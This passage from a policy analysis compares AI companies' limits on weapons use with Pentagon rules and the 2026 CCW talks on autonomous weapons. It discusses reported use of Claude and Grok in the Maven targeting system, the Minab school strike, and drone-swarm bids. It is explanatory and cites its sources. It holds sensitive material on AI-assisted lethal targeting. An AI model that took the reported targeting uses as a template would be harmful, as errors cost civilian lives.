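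The public evidence supports Amodei's claim fairly well for small models and for general-purpose models making decisions under pressure. There is little public evidence on the strongest models doing a narrow targeting job, which is where the claim would probably stop being true first.

Before anyone could judge whether a model is reliable enough to select targets, somebody would have to define "reliable enough." A useful standard would set the largest acceptable share of wrong strikes for a particular kind of target, in a particular kind of place, against an enemy who uses camouflage and decoys. An overall accuracy figure would not be enough, for the reasons in the opening example. The standard would also have to require enough trials. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one strike in a thousand is wrong, testers would need about 3,000 realistic trial strikes without a single mistake.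 They would have to repeat much of that work whenever the developer changed the model or the enemy found a new disguise.

Another option is to let the software select targets once it makes fewer wrong strikes than trained crews with the same information. This standard might be easier to meet because people also make mistakes, but testers would first have to measure how often crews make them. It would also allow a high error rate wherever crews perform badly.

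There is no public sign that any of the companies has named such a figure. None appears in Amodei's statements, OpenAI's principles and published contract clause, or the Pentagon's directive. Jensen and colleagues likewise write that they "do not establish what level of consistency is acceptable".

A company may have privately set a threshold for trusting a model to select targets. Publishing it could help an enemy, or lead a customer to demand the weapon as soon as a model passed. But without a published threshold, outsiders could not use a test result to show that Anthropic was wrong, whether it declared its models ready or continued to refuse this use.

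## Reports of how the models have been used in war

The US military already uses these models to help people select targets, though no developer is known to have named an error rate at which its model could select them itself. On 28 February 2026, the day after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads the US Central Command, called the effort nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) attributes much of this speed to the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built by Palantir.

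### What Maven does

Maven is a decision-support system that Palantir took over after Google withdrew in 2018. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) lists Maven's three main functions as generating targets, matching them with munitions and assessing the damage after a strike.

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) summarises a talk by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications into one picture, whereas commanders used to consult eight or nine systems. It also suggests which unit is best placed to strike and drafts a plan of attack. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes public demonstrations in which a user selects a target the AI has detected, compares nearby forces by distance, fuel and time to strike,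 and orders the attack.

Defense One, citing Shashank Joshi of The Economist, describes how several offices do the same work without such software. A commander asks for options, and intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets and a "no strike" list of places such as schools. Specialists choose weapons, a lawyer advises on the consequences, planners write the war plan, and operations staff issue orders. Maven shortens several of these steps, but people still approve the strikes.

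### What Claude and Grok contributed

Anthropic's model Claude became part of Maven in late 2024, according to Klare. A Washington Post story, quoted in Reece (2026), reported that during planning for the war Maven, "powered by Claude", suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Defense One describes a smaller role, in which Claude coordinates Maven's other models and makes the system easier to use but does not recommend targets itself. Both accounts could be accurate. If an officer asked Claude for the most important missile batteries, other software might compile the list, but Claude would still influence which targets the officer considered first.

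There is good evidence that Claude was part of Maven. Bloomberg's unnamed sources, in a story carried by Jewish World Review, independently called Claude central to the operations, and Dario Amodei has not denied that the military used it. The evidence for its exact tasks is much weaker. The Post attributed the claim about hundreds of targets to two people, and many later articles repeat that story, so they add little confirmation. The sources may also have been biased, because the Pentagon was cutting Anthropic off at the time and anyone who wanted to keep Claude had a reason to call it indispensable.

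In a sworn statement to a court in June, Stanley said that xAI's Grok "is deployed" in Maven to support missions that include targeting, as Air Force Times (2026) reports. He wrote that Maven's "frontier workflows" had enabled American forces to fire over 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets in 96 hours, and called this a testament to the efficiency that Grok made possible.

Stanley made his statement under oath and in his own name, which would normally make it more reliable than an anonymous official's. But he was helping the government fight a lawsuit over a gas plant that powers xAI's data centres, so he had a reason to stress Grok's importance. He did not explain what Grok did, and Novara Media's *US Military Used Musk's Grok AI to Fire 2,000 Missiles at Iran* notes that he gave no dates for its use. xAI's agreement to work on classified systems became public only days before the war, so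 Grok would have had little time to become important to the first strikes. The statement is strong evidence that Grok was supporting targeting by June, but weaker evidence that it did so in the first four days.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 dead, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed, according to Egypt Independent, which carries CNN's reporting. The building had once been part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard naval base. A fence was put up between them sometime between 2013 and 2016, but American intelligence records still listed the school as part of the base.

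Investigators submitted findings to Central Command in April, but the Pentagon had not released them by late November. The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the administration had not directly accepted blame, although the military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the school site. The public therefore has only leaked explanations, which have changed over time.

In March, officials told The New York Times that the mistake behind the Minab school strike was "unlikely to have been the result of new technology" and blamed human error. The Washington Post (2026) also reported that the target list probably contained an intelligence error. In July, three sources told CNN that officials had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike,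 report reveals* (2026), these warnings were in the Pentagon's own target-development software. The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times report, adds that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school.

A Bloomberg investigation in September gave AI a larger role, citing officials involved in the unreleased review, who blamed old intelligence, cuts to the staff responsible for preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system. The headline of International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) overstates this, since AI was one of several causes in the review as reported. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but its denial is compatible with the review, because software can work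 as designed while the people using it trust it too much.

All the explanations include the outdated record, but they differ on why nobody corrected it. The outdated record is a fairly reliable detail because several newsrooms with different sources reported it. AI's role is much less certain, because every account of it relies on officials who may want to shift blame to a machine, a contractor or another office. If CNN's sources are right, the failure came partly from trusting the software too little, because people disregarded a warning it gave.

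Whatever the cause, attackers have a legal duty to verify their targets. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI that merely copies current military tasks can speed up such errors. But some targeting experts hope that more automation will help, with software that compares target lists with public maps and flags conflicts for a person to check. Such a check might have identified the school.

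### Amodei's answer

In June a Bloomberg interviewer asked Amodei whether Claude had played a role in the strike. He replied, "I don't know what role Claude or any other AI had" (Manson and Chang, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Doesn't Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike*), and explained that Anthropic has no access to such information. He nevertheless said the use had not violated the company's policies. Anthropic's principle is that "a human makes the final decision", and he thought the military had followed it.

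The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) objects that someone who doesn't know how the military used the model cannot know whether it obeyed the principle. Amodei's two statements could both be true, since he could know that officers approve every strike in Maven without knowing what Claude did before a particular strike. But he would be relying on the Pentagon's general description of its procedures, which may be why he said only that he thought so.

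The more important weakness of Amodei's principle is that a bad human decision can satisfy it, as the approval at Minab apparently did. Amodei said the strike illustrated why the principle matters, but by his own account a human made the final decision, and the children still died. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, worries that officers will use the time AI saves them to make more decisions instead of better ones. "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?" he asked at a Stanford workshop that month.

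### How long someone could spend on each target

The value of an approval depends partly on how long the reviewer has to check the target. No public count exists of the people who reviewed targets for the Iran campaign, so any estimate of review time needs an assumption about staffing. Suppose that *n* reviewers are working at any time of day or night, and that one person checks each target. With *T* targets a day, each target gets 1,440*n*/*T* minutes, since a day has 1,440 minutes. The table applies this formula to three reported rates. The last comes from a White House count, reported by Klare, of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days.

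| Reviewers at work at any moment | 1,000 targets in 1 day | 2,000 targets in 4 days | 13,000 targets in 38 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 minutes | 2.9 minutes | 4.2 minutes |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 29 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 58 minutes | 84 minutes |
| 100 | 2.4 hours | 4.8 hours | 7 hours |

If 20 reviewers were on duty around the clock (40 people working twelve-hour shifts), they could spend about half an hour on each of the first day's targets. If the rules required two people to check every target separately, each person would have about a quarter of an hour per target. If a thorough check took one reviewer two hours, about 84 reviewers would have to be on duty around the clock.

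These figures probably understate the time available for the first day's targets, because planners had identified many of them before the war. Somebody could have checked the Minab site, a school building, weeks earlier. The calculation applies better to targets found during the fighting, when Maven could review damage reports and produce new lists within minutes. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, told O'Connor that operators' time for reviewing the intelligence is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow.

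Time alone is also not enough. A reviewer with half an hour might spend it reading a file that wrongly describes a school as part of a naval base. To find the error, the reviewer would have to consult a source the software had not used, or at least take the software's warnings seriously. Research on how people respond to machine advice is mixed, but none of it suggests that people can correct a mistake when the information they have hides it.

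A limit on fully autonomous weapons does not address any of this. In a Maven strike, software can detect, identify and rank an object and propose the weapon without breaching the limit, as long as an officer then approves the attack. Anthropic's exception would not have applied at Minab, even if Claude had put the school at the top of the list. OpenAI's published clause would not have applied either, since a model that recommends a target does not "independently direct" a weapon. Google's reported wording mentions target selection, but an officer's approval might count as the "appropriate" oversight and control it requires.

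### The contest for voice-directed drone swarms

The companies had meanwhile considered work much closer to autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's contest for drone-swarm software had five phases. The first covered only software, but later ones called for "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination", which presumably means an attack from start to finish. In the Defense Innovation Unit's announcement, Lieutenant General Frank Donovan said that the human, as "the ethical decision maker", must always understand what the system is doing and why, which is a weaker requirement than having a human approve each attack.

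Anthropic proposed using Claude to translate a commander's intent into digital instructions and coordinate a fleet of drones. A person familiar with the bid told Bloomberg that the plan did not involve using AI for autonomous targeting or weapons decisions. Anthropic also wanted a joint research programme with the Pentagon on developing and testing autonomous weapons safely. Anthropic thought the work would stay within its red line because a human could monitor the system and stop it if necessary, even though the result could be a lethal swarm. The Pentagon did not select the bid, and Bloomberg could not establish why.

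This is the best available evidence of how Anthropic applies its limit, though it comes from one unnamed person who may have wanted to defend the company. If that person is right, Anthropic considers a swarm outside its ban as long as a supervisor can stop it. Under the Pentagon's directive, such a swarm would still be an autonomous weapon if it selected its own targets. Claude might not pick the targets, but it would be coordinating drones that used other software to pick them.

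OpenAI was a partner in two successful bids by defence companies, one led by the vehicle-software firm Applied Intuition. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) cites two people who said that OpenAI's model would only translate commands, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targeting. This account is stronger than the one about Anthropic because Bloomberg also reviewed the Applied Intuition submission. OpenAI said its support would stay within its usage policies, which already prohibited developing or using weapons. It must therefore have considered translating commands separate from the weapon, or have been prepared to make an exception.

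That separation is convincing for simple orders. If a commander says "left" and the model produces the code for a left turn, the commander is directing the drone. An order to destroy the vehicles in a valley leaves many more decisions open, and OpenAI's role would stay small only if people or other companies' software made them.

SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI submitted a joint bid, which the Pentagon selected. Reuters could not independently verify Bloomberg's report that the companies took part, and neither company immediately responded to Reuters' questions. Neither has publicly explained how the bid fits with Elon Musk's signing of the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, and xAI has no published rule on conventional weapons that the bid could breach.

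Google withdrew from the Pentagon's drone swarm contest after an ethics review, but the records do not show that ethical objections caused the decision. According to UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, which reproduces Bloomberg's story, Google officially told the government that it lacked "resourcing". It later said it wanted to focus on projects where its models are most effective, and did not address questions about the review. Some of the Google staff working on the project were disappointed to leave.

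### How far drones in Ukraine choose for themselves

Most drones in Ukraine still depend on people to choose their targets. The Ukrainian manufacturers interviewed in Military Times' *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán* say a person always makes the final decision to strike. One interviewee said automatic targeting misses more than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. The manufacturers have an interest in sounding responsible, but these misses also give them a practical reason to keep a pilot.

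The article compares this with Pentagon data published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time and human analysts did so 84 percent of the time. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 percent. These figures are old and measure image recognition, so they are weak evidence about the language models in Maven today.

The V2U and the attack in Zaporizhzhia indicate that some Russian drones go further. There is no public evidence that a model from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or xAI has selected a target for a drone on either side. The known links to major developers are the small Nvidia computers found in Russian wreckage and the downloadable models that Russian developers have adapted for other military software. Investigators can find a chip or a stored vision program in wreckage, but they might not be able to tell whether a language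 model on a distant server had sent the drone its target. The Zaporizhzhia drone apparently had no antennas, so it could not have received a target in flight.

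## What states have proposed and agreed at the United Nations

No treaty deals specifically with weapons like the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia. States have discussed one in Geneva for more than a decade, and on 21 November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years drafting an "instrument", without deciding whether it will be legally binding. They now agree on a working definition of these weapons and on a statement that people must keep control of them. They removed most of the detail about what control involves so that every state would accept both.

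### How one state can block a treaty

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. Its rules on particular weapons are in separate protocols, including ones on landmines, incendiary weapons and unexploded shells left after wars. A 1995 protocol bans lasers designed to blind people. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons often cite it because states agreed to it before armies had used such lasers widely.

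The parties decide by consensus, so a decision passes only if no state formally objects. A state that dislikes a decision can let it through by staying silent. The parties must agree first on the agenda, then on a mandate to negotiate, and finally on the text, and a single objection at any of these stages is enough to stop the process.

A majority of parties is not enough to adopt a new protocol. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that, by September 2026, 70 parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text then under discussion. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript of a preparatory meeting that month, records Panama's suggestion to explore Article 8 of the convention, under which a majority of parties can call a conference on a new protocol.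 Seventy is a majority of the 128 parties, so supporters may already have enough votes to call one. However, the conference would have to adopt the protocol in the same way as the convention itself, which states adopted by consensus.

Opponents have a reason to block a treaty even though a protocol binds only the states that join it. A treaty can put pressure on states that stay out, by making a weapon disreputable and by restricting allies and suppliers. India told the September meeting that states should avoid stigmatising emerging technologies.

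Some states that don't oppose regulation also defend the consensus rule. Singapore argued that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building these weapons did not join. South Africa, which wants negotiations to begin, warned against moving them to another forum for a similar reason. The consensus rule keeps the major military powers in the talks, but it also lets them control the pace.

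### The talks since 2013

In 2013 the parties asked their chairperson to convene informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons, which took place annually from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2016 they created the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which is open to all parties. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that the law of war applies fully to these weapons, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, and that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine, but the principles do not ban anything. An attempt to start treaty negotiations failed at the Sixth Review Conference in 2021. In 2023 the parties told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", so that supporters and opponents of a treaty could work on the same text. The group's Dutch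 chair, Robert in den Bosch, produced a draft in 2024 and revised it over the remaining meetings.

Liu (2025) predicted in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the group might not reach consensus, and that even if it did, treaty negotiations might not begin until after 2026. The group did reach consensus, but only just. On the evening of the last day, Friday 4 September 2026, the chair proposed to "stop the clock". The meeting ended in the early hours of Saturday, though the report is dated Friday.

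### The two-tier approach

Most supporters of a treaty want it to prohibit some autonomous weapons outright and regulate the rest. The best-known version of this two-tier approach comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a special role in promoting the law of war. It has advocated two prohibitions since 2021.

One proposed rule would cover unpredictable weapons, whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. An attacker who can't foresee what a weapon will hit can't judge whether the attack is lawful. An obvious example would be a weapon that kept learning after launch, so that its target criteria changed.

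The other would cover weapons that target people. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes prohibiting, in all circumstances, any system "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The wording closely follows that of the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The prohibition would also cover a weapon whose target profile represents a person, such as one with software that looks for human shapes or particular faces.

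The Red Cross finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of unlawful killing. A tank remains a military object, but a soldier can surrender or be wounded at any moment, and the attacker must then hold fire. The Red Cross also fears that police forces would adopt these weapons or armed groups would obtain them.

Supporters of autonomous weapons could reply that software might one day recognise surrender better than a frightened soldier. That would weaken the argument about combat, but not the argument about the weapons spreading. The proposed rule is a categorical ban, however, so better technology would not lift it.

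The Red Cross proposal would limit what all other autonomous weapons could target, where and how long they could operate, and how many attacks they could make. It would also keep these weapons away from civilians and require people to supervise them and be able to switch them off in time. The table applies the proposal to two weapons discussed earlier.

| Red Cross rule | Phalanx gun on a ship at sea | Drone that hit Zaporizhzhia |
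|---|---|---|
| Predictable effects | Probably met, since it has a narrow task | Doubtful in a city |
| Does not target people | Met | Probably met, since the software reportedly looked for propane tanks |
| Attacks only objects that are military by nature | Met, if it fires at missiles | Not met |
| Limited area, duration and scale | Met, by its range and the crew's settings | Partly met, by the chosen place and the battery |
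| Used where there are no civilians | Usually met | Not met |
| People can supervise it and switch it off | Met | Not met, if it had no radio link |

The rule on targets, which is the least familiar, restricts autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. Other objects become lawful targets only because of their location, purpose or use. The Red Cross gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service. A weapon programmed to target that bus might destroy it after the soldiers have left. The rule greatly reduces this risk, although it doesn't protect people near a tank or other military object.

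The proposal would still allow autonomous weapons to kill soldiers. A weapon that attacks tanks, for example, targets the vehicles but will usually kill their crews. The 2018 industry pledge went further in this respect, because its signatories objected to letting a machine decide to take any human life.

### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The group's report contains a definition, prohibitions, a requirement of human control, and measures on testing, training and accountability. In den Bosch called it "a monumental result". Austria said it fell well below expectations because a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

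The 18 December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) defined a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components that together can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. A system could qualify even if it only damaged objects, or if its operator had set the target's parameters in advance. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, reports that states argued over the word "identify" at their September 2025 session. Because a system must do all three tasks by itself to qualify, each added verb narrows the definition.

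Before the group adopted the final definition, the chair put on record his understanding that whether a system meets it depends on what the system "is capable of", not on the purpose it was designed for, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September. The group had considered definitions based on purpose and had not adopted them. Defining systems by capability avoids the loophole in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 that depends on what developers intend.

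The definition treats a "specific group of targets" differently. The chair explained that this means a group the attackers have determined, such as a particular formation, and not a class of objects from which the system picks its own targets. The definition would therefore cover the Zaporizhzhia drone, because its operators had chosen only a type of object. The distinction closely resembles the one in the Pentagon's directive, and the case of the scattered tank formation is just as unclear under it.

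The December draft prohibited using autonomous weapons to attack civilians, and prohibited using any that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering or that nobody could use lawfully. All of this is already illegal with any weapon. A more useful clause prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. This was close to the Red Cross's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons, but Brazil and the Red Cross told the September meeting that the final report omits the clause. Neither the draft nor the final report prohibits weapons that target people.

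This helps explain why states disagree about whether they have accepted the two-tier approach. France and Spain said the report follows it, whereas Cuba regretted that it was missing. The report does separate prohibitions from regulations, but if the prohibitions only repeat existing law, a state that already obeys that law doesn't have to give up any weapon.

**Human control.** The report says that control and human judgment are needed to comply with the law. The Red Cross, which had long asked for this, called it significant. But the group did not agree on "meaningful human control", the standard many states prefer. Italy noted that people may exercise judgment and control "directly or indirectly". A commander who sets a drone's mission and launches it could claim indirect control. Türkiye put on record that the text does not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's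 use.

The requirement is therefore about as open to interpretation as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Red Cross complained that the report doesn't turn its findings into the specific guidance that developers and users of these weapons need.

Several other provisions were dropped in the final week of the talks. Human Rights Watch blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States" for weakening the text (*UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing*, 2026).

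| Subject | Earlier drafts | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons with unpredictable effects | Prohibited in attacks | Prohibition removed |
| Reliability, predictability, traceability and explainability | Required in the July 2026 draft | References removed |
| Changes a weapon makes to its own mission | Significant changes needed human intervention | Requirement removed |
| Legal review after a weapon is modified | Called for | Removed |
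| Design and development | Developers had to take the prohibitions into account | References removed |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Reference removed |
| Restriction to objects that are military by nature | In some earlier versions | Already gone from the July 2026 draft |

The removal of reliability is surprising because almost everyone in this debate, including the Pentagon, claims to want reliable weapons. The Pentagon's directive has detailed rules on testing. The United States may have objected to an international standard on reliability without objecting to reliability itself. It told the September meeting that the group had simply needed more time on some issues, including when to review modified weapons.

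The report also has little legal force. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that even the report's "must" clauses reflect only obligations that each state already has. The group asked the Review Conference to endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so delegations could accept a clause they disliked without committing to include it in a treaty.

### Whether existing law is enough

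States disagree mainly about whether the existing law of war is enough to govern these weapons. Every state in the talks accepts that it applies. Russia and the United States conclude that new binding rules are unnecessary, according to a March report in ThePrint based on a Reuters story. Others reply that the law places duties on states and people, not machines, which leaves a gap when software picks the target and nobody intended the result.

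Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions. It said that autonomous weapons have big advantages and could reduce the harm done in war, and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control. Russia's conduct weakens this argument. If existing law was enough to prevent an attack like the one reported in Zaporizhzhia, Russia either misread it or ignored it. A new treaty might not have restrained Russia either, but a clear rule against attacking objects that are not military by nature would have made it harder for Russia to call the attack lawful.

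The United States took a more constructive tone, praising the new definition and the passages on human judgment. It asked for several more years of work, with more sessions each year and subgroups on legal and technical questions. It also wanted states to voluntarily share information about how they comply with the law. Such exchanges could be useful, because outsiders know very little about how armed forces review these weapons, but they would also postpone the question of binding rules while the technology spreads.

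China's position is harder to classify. Unlike the United States and Russia, it has said that it could support a binding agreement once conditions are ripe. But it proposes to ban only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it describes as lethal, operating without human intervention or control throughout their task, impossible to stop once they start, indiscriminate in whom they kill, and able to learn and expand their abilities beyond what people expect. If a weapon needs all five features to be unacceptable, the ban would cover almost nothing. Adding a stop button would exempt a weapon, and armies have no obvious use for one that kills indiscriminately and can't be switched off. The V2U, a Russian drone that picks its own targets, would probably fall outside the ban because it aims its attacks at particular kinds of object.

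The table summarises what the main states wanted from the Review Conference. It draws on the September transcript and on diplomats' accounts of the November talks. Politico reported those accounts, and *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises them.

| State or group | Next step it wanted | View on binding rules |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Several more years of expert talks | Opposed; prefers voluntary guidelines |
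| Russia | A new mandate for discussion within the CCW | Opposed; existing law is enough |
| China | A mandate acceptable to everyone | Possible in principle, with a narrow ban |
| India | More time for structured discussion | Wary of stigmatising the technology or creating parallel rules |
| Israel | Continued discussion that does not prejudge the result | Resistant, according to two EU diplomats |
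| United Kingdom | A mandate with broad support | Resistant, according to the same diplomats |
| France | A new mandate, which could be for negotiations | A "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts |
| Germany | Work on "a meaningful instrument" | An "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol |
| Italy and Spain | A mandate that builds on the September text | Did not insist on binding rules in September |
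| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Negotiations | In favour of a binding protocol |

The European states all support the two-tier approach but disagree about negotiating a treaty. Austria and Ireland wanted a negotiating mandate immediately, and Austria argued that another round of discussion would not resolve any of the outstanding issues. France and Germany were closer to Austria and Ireland than to the United States but avoided committing to a treaty. Two-tier rules need not be legally binding, so a state can support the approach and still prefer a political declaration.

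Estimates of support for a treaty vary depending on what counts as support. Automated Decision Research, which monitors these talks for the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, lists 130 states that have at some time expressed general support for a binding instrument. By September, only 76, including six that are not parties to the convention, had said they would negotiate on the basis of the group's text. These counts come from campaigners but are based on public statements that anyone can check.

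Support is also weaker among the most active states. Of the 26 that spoke most often at the March 2026 session, 13 wanted a binding instrument, 8 did not, and 5 had not declared a position.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. The Red Cross, supported by the UN secretary-general and Pope Leo, had asked for binding rules within a year. On the first day Russia objected to the agenda, and the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Stanciuc, citing Politico, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union. Delegates negotiated informally instead, since a veto applies only to formal decisions.

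The parties announced a deal on 21 November. It gives the Group of Governmental Experts a two-year mandate, starting in 2027, to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons under the law of war. The group will report back in 2028. The decision doesn't mention a legally binding instrument. According to Jurist, the parties will decide only after the drafting is complete whether the text becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

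The new mandate is more than opponents of a treaty first offered and much less than supporters wanted. The previous mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument, whereas the new one is to "elaborate" the instrument itself. The General Assembly used the same word in 2019 when it set up a committee to write a treaty on cybercrime, which states adopted five years later. That mandate specified a convention from the start, but the new one leaves open whether the instrument will be binding. A state that opposes a treaty can therefore take part in drafting for two years and then refuse to make the result binding.

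The treaty's supporters had wanted to avoid this. In September, Brazil called a simple continuation of the group's work unacceptable, and Ireland said further conceptual discussion would run counter to the needs of the moment. The Red Cross delegate said the old mandate was "finished, concluded, finalised and done". In the final hours in November, however, Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that they did so because they feared leaving with nothing.

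Reports differ on who was responsible for the watered-down result. Stanciuc puts most of the blame on Russia because it used procedure to obstruct the talks. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the result to both Russia and the United States. Russia alone could have stopped a treaty, but the United States also played a part. It asked for voluntary guidelines, which made it easier for allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea to resist binding rules too.

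Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the result "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament" (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The Red Cross said it regretted that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", and repeated its call for binding rules. Stop Killer Robots described the outcome as the lowest common denominator and objected that it delays a ban on weapons that target people. At the midpoint of the conference, the coalition had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

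The Swiss view is defensible if the group uses its two years to restore the text it removed in September. Supporters will presumably try, and Norway argued that states could settle the outstanding issues while negotiating the instrument. But the consensus rule still applies, and the states that took out the references to reliability and predictability can object to them again.

### What votes in the General Assembly can do

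The UN General Assembly has 193 members and decides by majority, so no state can veto a resolution. It adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions. The United States voted in favour, and Russia and India voted against. The Assembly adopted a second resolution a year later, by 166 votes to 3 with 15 abstentions.

The United States has since changed sides. In November 2025 it joined Russia in voting against a further resolution in the First Committee, the Assembly's committee on disarmament. The vote was 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions. In October 2026, a month before the Review Conference, 163 states voted in favour in the committee. That is more than four-fifths of the UN's members, and more than twice as many as had said they were ready to negotiate on the Geneva text. The difference isn't surprising, because voting for a resolution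 is a much smaller commitment than promising to negotiate a treaty.

These resolutions are not binding, so the Assembly can't use them to order a state to give up a weapon or to order the CCW's parties to start negotiations. A resolution can be evidence of what states believe the law is, but it is weak evidence when major military powers vote against it, as Russia and the United States did in 2025.

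The UN General Assembly can still advance discussions on autonomous weapons. Its 2023 resolution asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views, and its next resolution on the subject set up consultations in New York in May 2025. The consultations were open to all UN members, including the many that have not joined the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) and so have no say in its decisions.

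The General Assembly could also launch treaty negotiations outside the CCW. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty to regulate the arms trade. Its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by vote within a week. The Assembly also convened the conference that produced the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Governments negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions outside the United Nations.

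The record of those treaties supports both sides of the argument about where to negotiate. No nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have not joined the treaties on mines and cluster munitions, and several of Russia's neighbours have recently left the mine treaty because they fear an invasion. But the mine treaty led many armies to destroy their stockpiles, and the legal trade in these mines largely ended, even though some of the biggest producers never signed. A treaty on autonomous weapons might affect suppliers similarly, but software is much easier to copy and conceal than mines.

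## How the companies' limits compare with the rules states are discussing

A treaty on autonomous weapons would bind governments, whereas the AI companies' limits are terms of sale. The two are hard to compare from their wording alone, so it helps to apply them to the same weapons. Suppose that a company's model does most of the work in each of these four systems:

- A hunter drone searches a district for people its software takes to be enemy fighters, and attacks them. It has no radio link after launch, so the model runs on board.
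- A ship's gun shoots down incoming missiles by itself while a sailor watches and can stop it.
- A language model on a remote server ranks possible targets, and an officer approves or rejects each one.
- A model on a server directs a swarm of armed drones. It picks enemy vehicles and sends drones to destroy them without asking anyone, but a supervisor can abort the attack.

A language model would probably be too slow to operate the gun, but the case is useful for testing whether a rule would cover a weapon that navies have used for decades. In the table, the answers for Anthropic follow Dario Amodei's statement of February 2026, not the stricter policy for ordinary customers. The answers for OpenAI and Google follow the contract wording that the companies or journalists have made public.

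| Rule | Hunter drone | Ship's gun | Target ranking | Swarm with an abort button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's stated limit | Not allowed for now | Probably allowed | Allowed | Unclear |
| OpenAI's contract | Not allowed, because the model would run on board | Allowed by the weapons clause, but only with the model on a server | Allowed | Unclear |
| Google's reported terms | Unclear | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Unclear |
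| Any lawful use | Allowed if lawful, which is unclear | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if lawful |
| Directive 3000.09 | Allowed after two senior reviews | Allowed without senior review | Not covered | Allowed after two senior reviews |
| Red Cross proposal | Banned | Allowed within limits | Not covered | Probably banned |

Only the Red Cross would permanently ban any of these four systems. OpenAI's one clear refusal depends on where the model runs, and its weapons clause does not clearly exclude any of the four.

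### Ranking targets for an officer

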